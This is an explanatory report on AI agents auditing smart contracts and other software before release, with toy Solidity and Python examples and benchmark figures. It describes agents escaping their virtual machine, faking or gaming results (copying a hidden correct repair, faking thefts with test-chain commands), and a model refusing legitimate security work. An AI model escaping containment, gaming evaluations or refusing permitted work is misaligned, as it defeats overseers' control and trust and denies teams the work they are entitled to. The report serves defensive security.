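    uint256 public constant totalSupply = 1000;
    mapping(address => uint256) public balanceOf;

    constructor(address alice, address bob) {
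        balanceOf[alice] = 100;
        balanceOf[bob] = 900;
    }

    // Estimates the caller's share of a possible payment to all holders
    function calculateReward(uint256 payment) public returns (uint256 share) {
        share = payment * balanceOf[msg.sender] / totalSupply;
        balanceOf[msg.sender] += share;
    }
}
```

Here `msg.sender` is whoever calls the function. Alice holds 100 of the 1,000 tokens, so her share of a 50-token payment to all holders is 5, which the function calculates correctly. Its last line then adds those 5 tokens to her balance, although no trade has taken place. A programmer could easily make this mistake by copying the line from the code that pays real rewards. One of the two flaws that agents found on BNB Chain was of this kind.

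The broken rule is that all balances together must equal the total supply. A developer can turn it into a test with Foundry, a common toolkit for building and testing contracts:

```solidity
contract RewardTokenTest is Test {
    address alice = makeAddr("alice");
    address bob = makeAddr("bob");
    RewardToken token = new RewardToken(alice, bob);

    function test_EstimateKeepsBalancesEqualToSupply() public {
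        vm.prank(alice); // the next call comes from Alice
        token.calculateReward(50);
        assertEq(
            token.balanceOf(alice) + token.balanceOf(bob),
            token.totalSupply()
        );
    }
}
```

The test fails because the balances now add up to 1,005.

Once somebody has written this test, finding the flaw doesn't require AI. The hard part is thinking of the rule and suspecting that a calculator might break it. An agent can help by proposing rules, but a developer has to confirm each one, because an agent that infers rules from faulty code may mistake a bug for intended behavior. A fuzzer can help find violations nobody suspected by calling the contract's functions in random order and checking the rule after each call.

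Ready-made auditing instructions don't remove the need for this step, because only a token's developers can write down what that particular token must guarantee its holders. The instructions also leave gaps. Of the 83 "skills" that Gao and colleagues collected, 41 cover reentrancy, where an attacker calls a contract again before it has finished updating its records, and 40 cover rounding and precision. Far fewer cover the manipulation of votes or of loans that last a single transaction, and half of the 83 cover nine or fewer of the 37 kinds of flaw the researchers distinguish.

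### Listing flaws and taking money

The forked chain should match the planned launch. The team should use its real deployment script and settings, since wrongly set parameters were enough to cause WebKeyDAO's loss, and connect the contract to copies of the exchanges and price sources it will use. A new token also needs a trading pool. Without one, an agent that inflated its balance could not sell the extra tokens, and the theft would show no profit. A small pool would also limit the profit, so the pool should hold as much as the team hopes to attract in a year, which may be far more than on launch day.

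Detecting flaws and exploiting them to steal money seem to take different abilities, so it makes sense to try several models at each. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Opus 4.6 was far ahead of Sonnet 4.6 at detection but slightly behind it at exploitation. Gemini 3 Pro came last of 26 configurations at detection but tied for fourth of 15 at exploitation.

An agent's failure to steal from a contract is weak evidence that the contract is safe, though a successful theft is excellent evidence of a flaw. The agents that failed to reproduce any of the 22 recent thefts studied by Peng and colleagues had up to six hours for each. They spent most of that time reading code and checking balances, knew too little about the outside contracts involved, and often gave up after repeated failed transactions. Newer models would probably do better, but a team should still give its agents notes on every partner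 contract and should not dismiss a listed flaw because no agent profited from it.

Developers can use one published tool to look for flaws and another to test whether an agent can steal funds. Paradigm has turned the EVMbench harness into an auditing agent, as Yukseloglu announced at the launch. A developer uploads the source code, chooses an agent and gets back a structured list of flaws. Xiao and colleagues designed SCONE-bench, the theft test, so that developers can also point its agent at a contract they have not yet deployed. Its forked chain, swap-routing tool and profit check work unchanged.

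EVMbench's theft test is less suitable for a rehearsal. According to OpenAI, it uses a clean local blockchain instead of a fork, sometimes with stand-ins for the outside contracts, and it handles only one blockchain at a time. It also replays transactions one after another, so it can't reproduce attacks that depend on precise timing.

EVMbench's grading method is worth copying. It replays the agent's transactions in a separate environment and blocks the unsafe commands that a test blockchain accepts. These commands let a developer set any account's balance or act as any user, so an agent could use them to fake a theft that would be impossible on the real blockchain. A team should therefore replay each claimed theft on a fresh fork, from an ordinary account, using only transactions that the real blockchain would accept. It should check balances only after the whole transaction finishes, because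 the contract could still cancel a transaction that is partway through.

When an agent reports a flaw without demonstrating a theft, the team has to read the report and try to write a failing test. Most of these reports probably won't be confirmed. Even with skills available, only a third of GPT-5.5's reports on EVMbench matched a listed flaw, though some of the others may have been real. At about seven reports per project, a small team can check them all.

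### Repairing the code

The repair to the toy contract is to delete the line that changes the balance and add the word `view`:

```solidity
function calculateReward(uint256 payment) public view returns (uint256 share) {
    share = payment * balanceOf[msg.sender] / totalSupply;
}
```

The test now passes, with balances of 1,000. The compiler will reject the function if a later programmer puts the faulty line back without removing `view`.

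A repair can break other code. If the code that pays real rewards relied on this function to credit holders, those holders would receive nothing after the repair. EVMbench therefore accepts a patch only if the project's original tests still pass and the known exploits fail. A team can apply the same standard to its own repairs.

The new test needs checking too, because a test that passes on any code is useless. Trail of Bits recommends mutation testing, in which a tool introduces bugs and checks whether the tests catch them. For the toy contract, the simplest version is to restore the old function and confirm that the test fails.

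The agents should then search again, with one of them looking specifically for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the code. Verus, a blockchain project, lost money to an attack in July 2026, about two months after an earlier one. The security firm Blockaid traced both attacks to the same bridge contract and the same class of bug, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*.

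### What human auditors add

The most useful comparison of agents with paid auditors comes from Mansouri, in *AI Smart Contract Audit*, published in November 2026. Mansouri's company, Dedaub, took eight audits that it had already completed and had agents audit the same code without seeing the reports. Six of the projects were in Solidity, and the other two were for the Sui and TON blockchains. Each original audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days. The table combines the results of all the agents and counts only bugs rated medium or higher:

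| Severity | Auditors found | Agents found these too | Every agent missed | Only agents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 14 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 24 | 14 |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 29 | 16 |

The medium-severity bugs that agents missed tended to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. The table overstates what a single agent finds, because it counts a bug if any of the agents found it. The typical agent, working alone on the six Solidity projects, found 45% of the bugs the auditors found.

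These figures also allow a rough estimate of what everybody missed. The agents found 32 of the auditors' 61 bugs, or 52%. If they found the same share of all the serious bugs in the code, their total of 48 implies that there were

48 / 0.52, or about 92.

Auditors and agents together found 77 bugs, which leaves about 15 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that bugs people struggle to find are no harder than usual for agents, but a subtle accounting error is likely to escape both.

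Each agent ran only once. Dedaub sells audits, so it has an interest in finding that people are still needed, but it did publish 16 serious bugs that its own auditors had missed. The audits date from before its staff used AI, so the comparison is between people alone and agents alone. A current audit probably already includes some of what an agent would find, so a team that runs agents first shouldn't expect them to add 26% to it.

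Results from live contests vary more. In March 2026, Cecuro's *93 findings. Zero valid* (2026) reported that five agents running Opus 4.6 entered three contests and produced 93 findings, none of them real. Cecuro, which sells a competing tool, gave the agents no special tools or prompts. The system that Xue and colleagues entered in a November contest did far better, probably because it had better models and its developers filtered the reports first. A team shouldn't pass raw agent output to its auditors.

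Agents are most helpful before the human audit starts. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* recommends this order so that auditors spend less time on common mistakes and more on logic and how contracts interact. Nethermind sells both agent and human audits, but the Dedaub results support the advice. The auditors should receive the list of rules, the tests and the team's reasons for dismissing any reports. They should also examine the exact version the team will deploy, because later changes would be unaudited.

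Smart-contract teams can afford to audit with agents. In Dedaub's test, a single short prompt to a leading model cost between $13 and $22 per 10,000 lines of code. The most elaborate pipeline cost about $756 and scored highest. Mansouri reports that the best purpose-built agent found 60% of the serious bugs and a plain model found 45%. But the elaborate pipeline's score covers only four of the six Solidity projects, so the size of the gap is uncertain. For a contract that will hold a lot of money, even a smaller gain would justify the higher cost.

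### Flaws that the procedure can miss

A profit test misses flaws that only freeze money. Suppose the developers of the toy token pay every holder directly each time somebody makes a transfer. A blockchain limits how much computation one transaction may use. If the limit is 15 million units and each payment uses 5,000, transfers fail for everyone once there are more than 3,000 holders. Anybody could cause this by sending tiny amounts to thousands of new accounts. They would earn nothing, so an agent rewarded only for profit has no reason to try. The team can catch the flaw by adding a written rule that any holder can always transfer their own tokens, and testing it with 10,000 holders. The team can also ask an agent to break each rule on the list, whether or not doing so makes money.

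A forked chain also contains only the contracts that exist on the day of the test. Say a vault records a deposit of 100 whenever a user sends 100 tokens. Months later, without changing the vault's code, the team starts accepting a new token that keeps 1% of every transfer. The vault now receives 99 and records 100. After 100 deposits it owes 10,000 tokens and holds 9,900, so the first 99 withdrawals empty it and the last depositor gets nothing. Developers can prepare for some of these problems by writing their own contracts that behave badly and testing against them, such as a token that charges a fee or a price source that suddenly doubles its price.

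Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security Report* found that 6 of the quarter's 28 attacks on smart contracts hit audited projects, including Resolv Labs, which had been audited 18 times. Resolv's attacker used a stolen key to create 80 million unbacked tokens, so another code audit would not have prevented the loss.

### Stolen keys

Most of the money that crypto projects lost in the first half of 2026 was not taken through ordinary coding mistakes. CryptoPotato reports Blockaid's estimate that misuse of privileged keys, the secret codes that control a project's money or its contracts, accounted for close to three quarters of the losses. Other firms sort the same thefts differently. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) counts "wallet compromise" separately, and Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security Report* groups keys with signers and infrastructure:

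| Firm | Period | Total lost | Lost through keys and access | Coding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockaid | First half of 2026 | $1.1 billion in 212 incidents | About $790 million (72%) | Nearly four in five incidents |
| CertiK | First half of 2026 | Over $1.3 billion in 344 incidents | Over $444 million (about 34%) | – |
| Hacken | Second quarter | $764 million in 67 incidents | 88% | 44 incidents, about 11% of losses |

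Much of the disagreement concerns KelpDAO, which lost about $292 million when attackers faked a message between blockchains. Its bridge relied on a single validator to approve such messages. Blockaid's $790 million can be right only if it includes this theft, because the remaining losses are too small. Without the theft, the share for keys would be about 45%. CertiK cannot have counted both KelpDAO and the $285 million theft from the exchange Drift as wallet compromise, because together they exceed its total for that category.

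Under any of these definitions, a code audit would have left hundreds of millions of dollars exposed. But two thefts make up half of Blockaid's total, and Blockaid links both to North Korean state hackers, who choose large targets. A small team launching a token is more likely to lose money to a coding flaw, because coding flaws cause most incidents.

Protecting keys takes a different kind of review. OpenZeppelin's *Introducing Blockchain Operational Security Assessments* describes interviews with the staff who run the systems, checks on how a project stores its keys and who holds which powers, and questions such as what would happen if someone hacked a developer's laptop.

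Agents can still help with part of the problem, because the code determines how much a stolen key can do. After the ordinary theft test, the team can run another in which the agent holds one administrator key. Mike Blank of R3, a blockchain company, told Ng that the real difference will be between projects where a stolen key "can drain everything" and those where it can only pause operations. If the agent empties the contract with one key, the team should divide that key's powers before launch.

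Cantina's *EVMbench Is a Line in the Sand for Onchain Security* recommends limiting the damage by design, with strictly separated roles, parts the team can pause, limits on how fast money can leave, and rehearsed responses to an attack. If a contract lets out at most 5% of its original funds per hour and the team takes three hours to notice a theft and pause the contract, it loses at most 15%. Drift lost its $285 million within 12 minutes, too quickly for most teams to react by hand. A withdrawal limit protects against a stolen key only if that key can't be used to raise the limit.

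### Permanent or upgradable?

An audit describes what the auditors and tools of that month could find. Between June and October 2026, the typical agent in Dedaub's tests went from finding 23% of the auditors' bugs in the Solidity projects to finding 45%. If the newer agents still find everything that the older ones did, they also find

(45 – 23) / (100 – 23), or about 29%

of the bugs that June's agents missed. So a contract with a hidden flaw that passed in June had nearly a three in ten chance of failing the same kind of audit four months later, with no change to its code. An attacker gets the benefit of the newer agents as well. Attacks are also getting cheaper. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount of text a Claude model had to process to produce a working exploit fell by about two thirds in under six months.

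This changes the choice between a permanent contract and one the team can upgrade. A permanent contract protects users from the team and from anyone who steals the team's keys, but nobody can repair it. An upgradable contract lets the team fix vulnerabilities that later models find, but anyone who steals the upgrade key can change the code too.

Let a be the chance per year that an attacker would exploit a flaw if the code never changed, r the chance that the team would find and repair such a flaw first, and k the chance per year that somebody misuses the upgrade key. If either kind of attack would lose the same amount, upgradability is worthwhile when

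a × r > k.

With a = 5% and r = 60%, the upgrade key prevents a loss in 3% of years, which justifies a 1% risk from the key itself. If a team never looks at its code again, r is close to zero, so the key adds risk and almost no protection. Truebit's team could replace its contract but left the flaw in place for years. The formula leaves out two drawbacks of upgradeable contracts. A stolen upgrade key may expose everything, while a single flaw might expose only part, and each new version can introduce new flaws, so the team has to repeat the whole audit.

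Better agents arrive every few months and raise *a*. They also raise *r*, but only for a team that uses them. For a contract with substantial money and an active team, this favors keeping the ability to upgrade, at least at first, and working hard to protect the upgrade key. For a small, simple contract that nobody maintains, permanence is safer, ideally with a cap on how much money it can hold.

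Some teams make every upgrade wait a day or two before it takes effect, so that users can withdraw if they distrust it. The delay limits the damage a stolen upgrade key can do, but when an upgrade fixes a flaw, it also makes the new code public before the fix takes effect, and attackers can use that code to find the flaw. A team with such a delay therefore needs a separate way to pause the contract immediately. Ideally, the pause key could do nothing else, so that a thief who stole it could stop the contract but not take the money.

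### Reviewing after deployment

Some people in the industry think even continuous defence is hopeless. Manuel Aráoz, co-founder of OpenZeppelin, said in May 2026 that all of DeFi, the lending and trading services built on smart contracts, was now unsafe, and advised friends and family to take their money out. The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe* notes that this included long-established projects such as Aave and Compound. OpenZeppelin distanced itself and called the threat real but manageable, according to The Defiant's *OpenZeppelin Pushes Back After Ex-CTO Declares All of DeFi Unsafe*. OpenZeppelin sells protection against that threat, while Aráoz's warning leaves out that defenders can also use agents to find flaws. How manageable the threat is will depend partly on whether teams keep searching for flaws after launch.

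In The Block's *Solflare CEO says AI security reviews are essential* (2026), Vidor Gencel, chief executive of the Solana wallet maker Solflare, says the company uses AI reviews from the first specification to the monitoring of live systems, instead of relying on one-time audits. Several teams must also approve new code before deployment. Gencel's reason is that AI models are good at combining several small attacks into a large one. This is the company's own account, and it includes no figures on what the reviews have caught.

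A team could reasonably repeat the agent audit whenever a much better model comes out, before every upgrade, and whenever the contract starts to rely on a new token, exchange or price source. At Dedaub's prices, running the expensive pipeline monthly on 5,000 lines would cost about $4,500 a year, and reading the reports would probably cost more. Each agent's ten most severe findings on an audited project included, on average, about one serious bug that the auditors had missed. That code was older, and a team that repeats the search should find fewer bugs each time.

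A bug bounty adds outside searchers, but agents have made reports so easy to write that teams have to filter them. HackenProof told Ng that AI now handles 70% of its submissions without a person. Since October, the team behind Firedancer, software that helps run Solana, has required researchers seeking a bounty to destroy one unit of Solana's currency for each report. They lose it even if the flaw turns out to be a duplicate. The rule should discourage guesswork, but it also penalises skilled researchers who report a real flaw shortly after someone else.

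Abandoned contracts are the hardest to protect this way because nobody reads the new reports. Blockaid counted about five attacks on such contracts in May and June 2026, two of them involving Aztec Connect, an old service of the Aztec network. A team that no longer plans to review a contract should block new deposits, if the code allows it, and urge users to withdraw their money.

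## How can other software teams use agents before each release?

Most software is much larger than a smart contract, and it keeps changing. Google is moving Chrome to a major version every two weeks, and curl's developers merge about 11 changes a day. A single audit before launch would soon be out of date, so a team needs one deep search of its existing code, followed by a quick search of every change.

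| When | What agents do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, and after major redesigns | Draft a threat model | Who may do what, and which data to distrust |
| At the start, and when a much better model comes out | Search the whole codebase | Which parts to search first |
| For every proposed change | Read the change and the code around it | Whether to accept the change |
| For every finding | Write a test that demonstrates the flaw | How serious it is |
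| For every confirmed flaw | Draft a repair, then try to get around it | Whether the repair is right |
| Before release | Rerun the tests on the finished version | Whether to ship |

### From a written rule to a failing test

Suppose a company sells an invoicing service. Alice and Carol work for one customer, and Bob works for another. The program fetches invoices by number:

```python
def get_invoice(user, number):
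    return invoices[number]
```

If Bob types in the number of one of Alice's invoices, he gets it. As with the Home Assistant flaw, nothing crashes, and only a rule makes this behaviour a flaw. The team should write that rule in its threat model: people may read their own company's invoices and no others. An agent that knows the rule can turn its suspicion into a test, which expects the program to refuse:

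```python
def test_other_company_cannot_read():
    with pytest.raises(Forbidden):
        get_invoice(bob, 17)  # invoice 17 belongs to Alice's company
```

The test fails, and anyone on the team can run it without reading the agent's explanation.

Agents can draft the threat model too. Anthropic offers some customers a tool that maps a codebase and picks out likely targets. Codex Security, the code-scanning product described in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), writes a threat model if the team doesn't have one. But an agent that saw only the function above might conclude that any user is allowed to read any invoice, so a developer has to correct the draft.

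The document can be short. Roman Gushchin, who built an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, wants a short list of ideas that are hard to grasp from the code, and he suspects that long documentation could do harm. At Google, a separate "critic" agent checks the findings against the Chrome teams' notes on what each part of the code may trust.

### Searching the code a team already has

Mozilla has published the most detailed account of such a search. It first scanned Firefox with Anthropic using Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's announcement as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Firefox 150 then fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

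The new model was only part of the reason for the improvement. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that after the first batch of reports, its engineers built their own harness on top of their fuzzing system. They began by using Opus 4.6 to look for one kind of flaw, escapes from the sandbox, which is the restricted process that contains a hijacked web page. They watched the agent work and adjusted its instructions before running many agents at once, each searching a single file on a temporary virtual machine. When Mythos Preview arrived, they could swap it into the existing system. Firefox 148 was tested without that system, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the model, the harness and the scale of the search.

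Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One of the flaws it has published, which fuzzers had missed for years, resembles the one in FFmpeg. Firefox capped the number of rows that an HTML table cell could span, but a cell set to span all the remaining rows bypassed the cap, and a table with more than 65,535 rows then overflowed a 16-bit field.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of these, 271 were found by Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150, 41 were reported by outsiders, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 were also found by Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases. Another third came from the same system running other models. The rest, roughly 37 bugs, came from fuzzing and other older techniques. That is more than Mozilla fixed in a typical month of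 2025, so agents have not made these techniques redundant.

The agents' failures also showed that one of Mozilla's defenses was working. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates that JavaScript objects share. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of fixing each case, and its logs contain many failed attempts by agents to use this route. A change like this protects against flaws that no search has found yet. So does rewriting a program in a language that prevents memory errors, but teams would still need to search for other flaws. According to daniel.haxx.se, curl had 81 confirmed flaws for the year by November, and such a language would probably have prevented only 14 of them.

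Cloudflare also had early access to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives no totals, but it describes a search of more than 50 repositories. The company first tried an ordinary coding agent, but estimates that one session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository. It now runs about 50 agents at a time, each looking for one kind of attack in one area of the code.

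After a second agent confirms a flaw in a shared library, Cloudflare has further agents examine each program that uses the library and check whether an outsider's data can reach the faulty code. Cloudflare considers this step the most important. A company can do this because it has the source code of its own products. Curl's maintainers cannot inspect every application that uses curl, which is one reason their judgments of what counts as a security flaw differed so often from the results of Anthropic's scanner.

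Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's team considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, while Cloudflare says it tuned its system to over-report. Both can be true if the comparison covers only the findings left after the checking agents have filtered them. Cloudflare saw more false positives in C and C++ than in languages that prevent memory errors.

It also found that Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate work. The model once declined to research a project and then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. A refusal can look like a clean result if the harness records only findings, so a team should log refusals separately and rerun those searches.

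### How quickly can a team repair what it finds?

Teams that own their code can repair it much faster than open-source volunteers. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. At about the same time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code without going through coordinated disclosure. The customer figure is evidence of speed but weak evidence of accuracy, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of customers, the severity of the flaws or the number of findings that customers rejected.

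OpenAI's figures are larger but harder to interpret. Between March and June 2026, Codex Security scanned over 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) in more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, a little more than two per codebase. The software automatically classified another 500,000 as fixed, but developers may have rewritten or deleted some of that code for other reasons.

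Published accounts give little detail on what these searches cost to run, but staff time is probably the larger expense. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others did triage and testing. Google says that triaging one security report by hand used to take 5 to 30 minutes or more. At that rate, triaging 2,000 findings would take about 170 to 1,000 hours, before any repairs. Google has since automated much of this work and estimates that the automation saves hundreds of hours a month.

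A team can avoid a backlog that it cannot clear by searching in stages. Say the first search of a codebase finds 300 flaws, the team can repair 20 a week, and reviews of new changes turn up 5 more old flaws each week. Clearing the backlog takes

300 / (20 – 5) = 20 weeks.

A team that can repair only 6 flaws a week needs 300 weeks to repair 1,800. That team should search the code that handles untrusted data and repair what it finds there before searching further. Even well-staffed efforts fall behind. Trail of Bits lists 1,376 of the 2,055 issues it has reported to open-source projects as ones that still need a patch written.

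### Searching every change

A flaw is easiest to repair in a proposed change, because the author still remembers the code and no user has it yet. The strongest models caught about three quarters of the flawed changes that Yang and colleagues collected, and Chrome's agents blocked more than 20 flaws in May. The Linux kernel provides a larger experiment, which its developers debate in public.

Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced a system that reviews every change sent to the kernel's main mailing list and several others. He works at Google, which pays for the computing, and Sashiko mostly uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. He tested it on 1,000 recent kernel bugs whose fixes named the change that introduced them. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, up from a little over 30% a couple of months earlier.

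Human reviewers had missed all of those bugs. If a team's reviewers miss 40 such bugs before a release, a tool with the same detection rate would catch about 21. Gushchin thinks a 100% detection rate is out of reach because some bugs, such as certain performance problems, are almost impossible to see by reading the code. Many of the bugs have nothing to do with security, so the 53% is not a detection rate for security flaws.

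Developers disagree about how often Sashiko raises false alarms. Gushchin says it is rarely completely wrong but sometimes raises trivial points. Andrew Morton, a senior kernel developer, wants to make it compulsory for changes to the kernel's memory management and puts its hit rate at about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, objects that this figure counts reviews, not individual comments, so a review with one correct comment and four wrong ones counts as a hit.

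*What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. The analysis covers 466 findings in 204 reviews of memory-management changes. If 60% of those reviews, or 122, had one real bug each, then only

122 / 466, or 26%

of the findings were real. If every finding in those 122 reviews was real, the share would be about 60%. The truth is probably somewhere between, and a developer who has to answer each comment would notice the difference.

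The same analysis found that 19% of Sashiko's reviews also reported old bugs in nearby code that the author hadn't written, which was another source of irritation. A team can avoid this by sending old bugs to a shared backlog and showing the author only the problems that the change causes. About 12% of the findings concerned interactions between new and existing code. These seem especially valuable because the NSS flaw arose from such an interaction.

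Kernel developers differ in how willing they are to tolerate Sashiko. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) objected to the bot adding a formal statement of review, which kernel developers reserve for people. He also complained about its false positives and misleading comments. Tso (2026) replied that the developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, had decided to accept Sashiko's help. He compared it to an automated testing service from Intel, which kernel developers tolerated because its reports were useful and contained little noise. Gushchin planned to let each part of the kernel choose whether to receive reviews by email, which seems wise given these differences.

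Curl's experience is more favourable. Stenberg writes in *A human in control* (2026) that AI reviewers commonly find another issue or two in a complicated change after people have run out of objections, and that these are worth fixing more often than not. He still considers human reviews much better, partly because they keep a change consistent with the project's design, and a person approves everything that curl merges. He gives no counts, but curl's maintainers have been severe critics of AI reports, so their continued use of these tools is some evidence that they help.

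### Can agents write the repairs?

Agents can repair many flaws correctly, but ordinary tests miss some of the bad repairs. Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's contest, gave ten combinations of model and coding agent the 63 flaws from the final (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). For each flaw, the agent received an input that caused a crash and had three attempts at a repair. A patch passed if the program compiled, passed its existing tests and no longer crashed on that input. The team then read all 630 patches.

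The best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, up from 33 in a similar test of a 2025 model. But only about 80% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were right. So for the best combination roughly 56 passed, and 11 of those were wrong. The 7 that failed would do no harm, because the team would know about them. These were the commonest mistakes in the 145 wrong patches that had passed the checks:

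| Mistake | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed normal behaviour | 55 | Added a needed check, but also skipped the work that followed it |
| Hid the symptom | 38 | Enlarged a block of memory instead of correcting the size calculation |
| Too weak a check | 28 | Limited a request for memory, but still allowed huge ones |
| Trusted the wrong value | 15 | Relied on a length that the attacker's own message supplied |
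| Wrong kind of protection | 15 | Restricted a dangerous Log4j feature instead of switching it off |

Some patches made more than one mistake, and the reviewers disagreed about four.

A repair to the invoicing service could easily make the first mistake:

```python
def get_invoice(user, number):
    invoice = invoices[number]
    if invoice.author != user:
        raise Forbidden
    return invoice
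```

Bob can no longer read Alice's invoice, so the test passes. But neither can Carol, who works with Alice and needs it. The condition should have been `invoice.company != user.company`. A second test would have caught the mistake:

```python
def test_colleague_can_read():
    assert get_invoice(carol, 17) == invoices[17]
```

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how often this second kind of test matters. They collected 112 real bugs and the tests that the original developers added when fixing them. Opus 4.7's patches stopped the proof of concept in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%, so about a third of the apparent repairs failed. The projects' older tests caught few of these failures, since 94.6% of the patches passed them. If Claude Security's customers had accepted Opus 4.7's drafts without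 review and the same rate applied, nearly 700 of their 2,100 repairs would have been faulty. The true number is probably lower, because customers may have reviewed the drafts and a developer's test can reject a safe repair that differs from the developer's own.

Stopping the proof of concept does not show that a patch is correct, even when the model knows how to build and test the project. When Le and colleagues gave an older model, Sonnet 4.0, this information for C and C++ projects, the share of patches that stopped the proof of concept rose from 72% to 92%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%.

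A team repairing its own code has one advantage over these experiments, which is that its agents can freely use earlier fixes in the project's history. In one trial, an agent repairing a tool that removes dangerous code from web pages searched that history, found the fix for an earlier, related bug and followed it almost line by line. Le and colleagues treat this as a leak that would spoil a benchmark, but a good developer would do the same in real work.

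Results are worse on the hardest flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) found that only 26% of AI patches fixed the flaw without causing new problems. The password manager company had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 write thousands of patches for six complex flaws in software such as Linux and Chrome. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) objects that the study's grading system, by 1Password's own account, missed most of the defects it should have caught. If so, the 26% figure is unreliable, and the true share of good patches would be lower. The results also may not hold for ordinary flaws, because the six were chosen for their difficulty.

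People get repairs wrong too. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes a repair that introduced a new bug because its developer assumed that a function signalled success only by returning zero, when any larger number also meant success. *P2Patch* (2026) found official repairs that fixed only part of a published flaw. Some of these gaps remained until at least August 2026, though not every gap was reachable by an attacker.

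The P2Patch system catches incomplete repairs by attacking each draft. When it finds an exploit that still works, it adds it to the tests the next draft must pass. In the invoicing service, such an agent might discover that Bob can still get Alice's invoice through a yearly export that never checks the company. If the team doesn't look for these gaps, somebody else probably will. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces repairs, an "army" of researchers uses AI to look for omissions in them.

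Asking several agents for a repair also helps. Team Atlanta had a model choose among patches that had passed the checks, and the chosen patches were as good as or better than those of the best single agent. Three candidates were enough. Google does something similar for most Chrome flaws. One agent proposes several repairs, another judges them, and others write tests for each system that Chrome runs on. A developer then reviews the result. This review matters because when Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, a few that went out fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else.

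### Containing the agents

In a test by Trail of Bits, GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from its virtual machine three times, the last time by combining three zero-days it had found on its own. A virtual machine is still worth using, but an agent might escape from it, so the team should keep customer data, passwords and release-signing keys off the host computer.

Google is stricter when scanning Chrome. Its agents can read the source code but not run it. They work on locked-down machines without general internet access, where a filter allows network requests only for approved programs and destinations. They also can't change the system or open files outside certain folders. Agents that can't run code can't prove their findings, so Google's triage system reproduces them in a separate step. Mozilla and Cloudflare let their agents compile and run tests, which proves findings faster but makes strict isolation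 more important.

Too much access can also spoil the results. In an early version of the experiments by Le and colleagues, the agent ran with full administrator rights and was told to look in a folder that also held the correct repair, which it found and copied. A team that tests its agents on old bugs could make the same mistake and greatly overestimate the agents' abilities. Even with web search switched off, an agent with a command line can download files itself, so the network connection has to be closed from outside.

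Teams should also limit access to the results to the people doing the repairs, because a collection of unrepaired flaws, each with a working demonstration, would save an attacker most of the work.

### Deciding when to hold a release

A rule for holding a release has to be strict enough to stop dangerous flaws but still let the team ship. Mozilla's severity rules are a good model for the strictness. Mozilla rates a bug high if ordinary browsing could trigger it and a sanitizer reports certain memory errors. It usually doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use the bug, because that takes time and a failed attempt might be misleading. PHP's developers had set aside a real weakness for that reason.

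Curl shows why the rule can't cover everything that an agent reports. Most of the mistakes that Anthropic's scanner found there were ordinary bugs, and 11 of the reported bugs were still waiting for a repair when Stenberg wrote about them. A project that held its release for all of them might not have released for weeks. A reasonable rule for flaws in new code would be:

| Finding in new code | Decision |
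|---|---|
| A test proves it, an outsider can trigger it, and it misuses memory or breaks a written rule | Hold the release |
| A test proves it, but only through a use that the product doesn't support | Ship, and repair it by a set date |
| Unproven, in code that handles untrusted data | A named developer settles it before release |
| Unproven, elsewhere | Ship, and add it to the backlog |

A flaw that users already have is a reason to release sooner. Holding the release does not protect people who are running the faulty version, and it delays every other repair in the new one. When curl's team confirmed the serious upload flaw in September, it brought its next release forward by two weeks.

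The rule should also cover third-party components. Chrome has more than 2,300 of them across its related projects, and about 1,700 reach users in some form. Google used to rely on feeds of known flaws to decide what to update. It is now moving all of these components to automatic updates, because waiting for a flaw to be published gives attackers time to exploit it. An update can introduce new flaws, so it should go through the same agent review as an in-house change.

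## Does testing before release still protect when attackers use the same agents?

A team that uses AI agents to search every change before release will still ship some flaws, and anyone can then run the same agents on the released software. How well the team's search protects users depends on which flaws attackers can still find and whether finding them is worth the effort.

### Who has the advantage?

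Developers see the code first, and nobody else is running it until they release it, so they can repair a flaw without an embargo, a CVE number or an update for users to install. They have the source code with its comments, and they know what the program is supposed to do. They also need fewer skills than an attacker because, as Epoch AI points out, they can repair a weakness without building an exploit for it.

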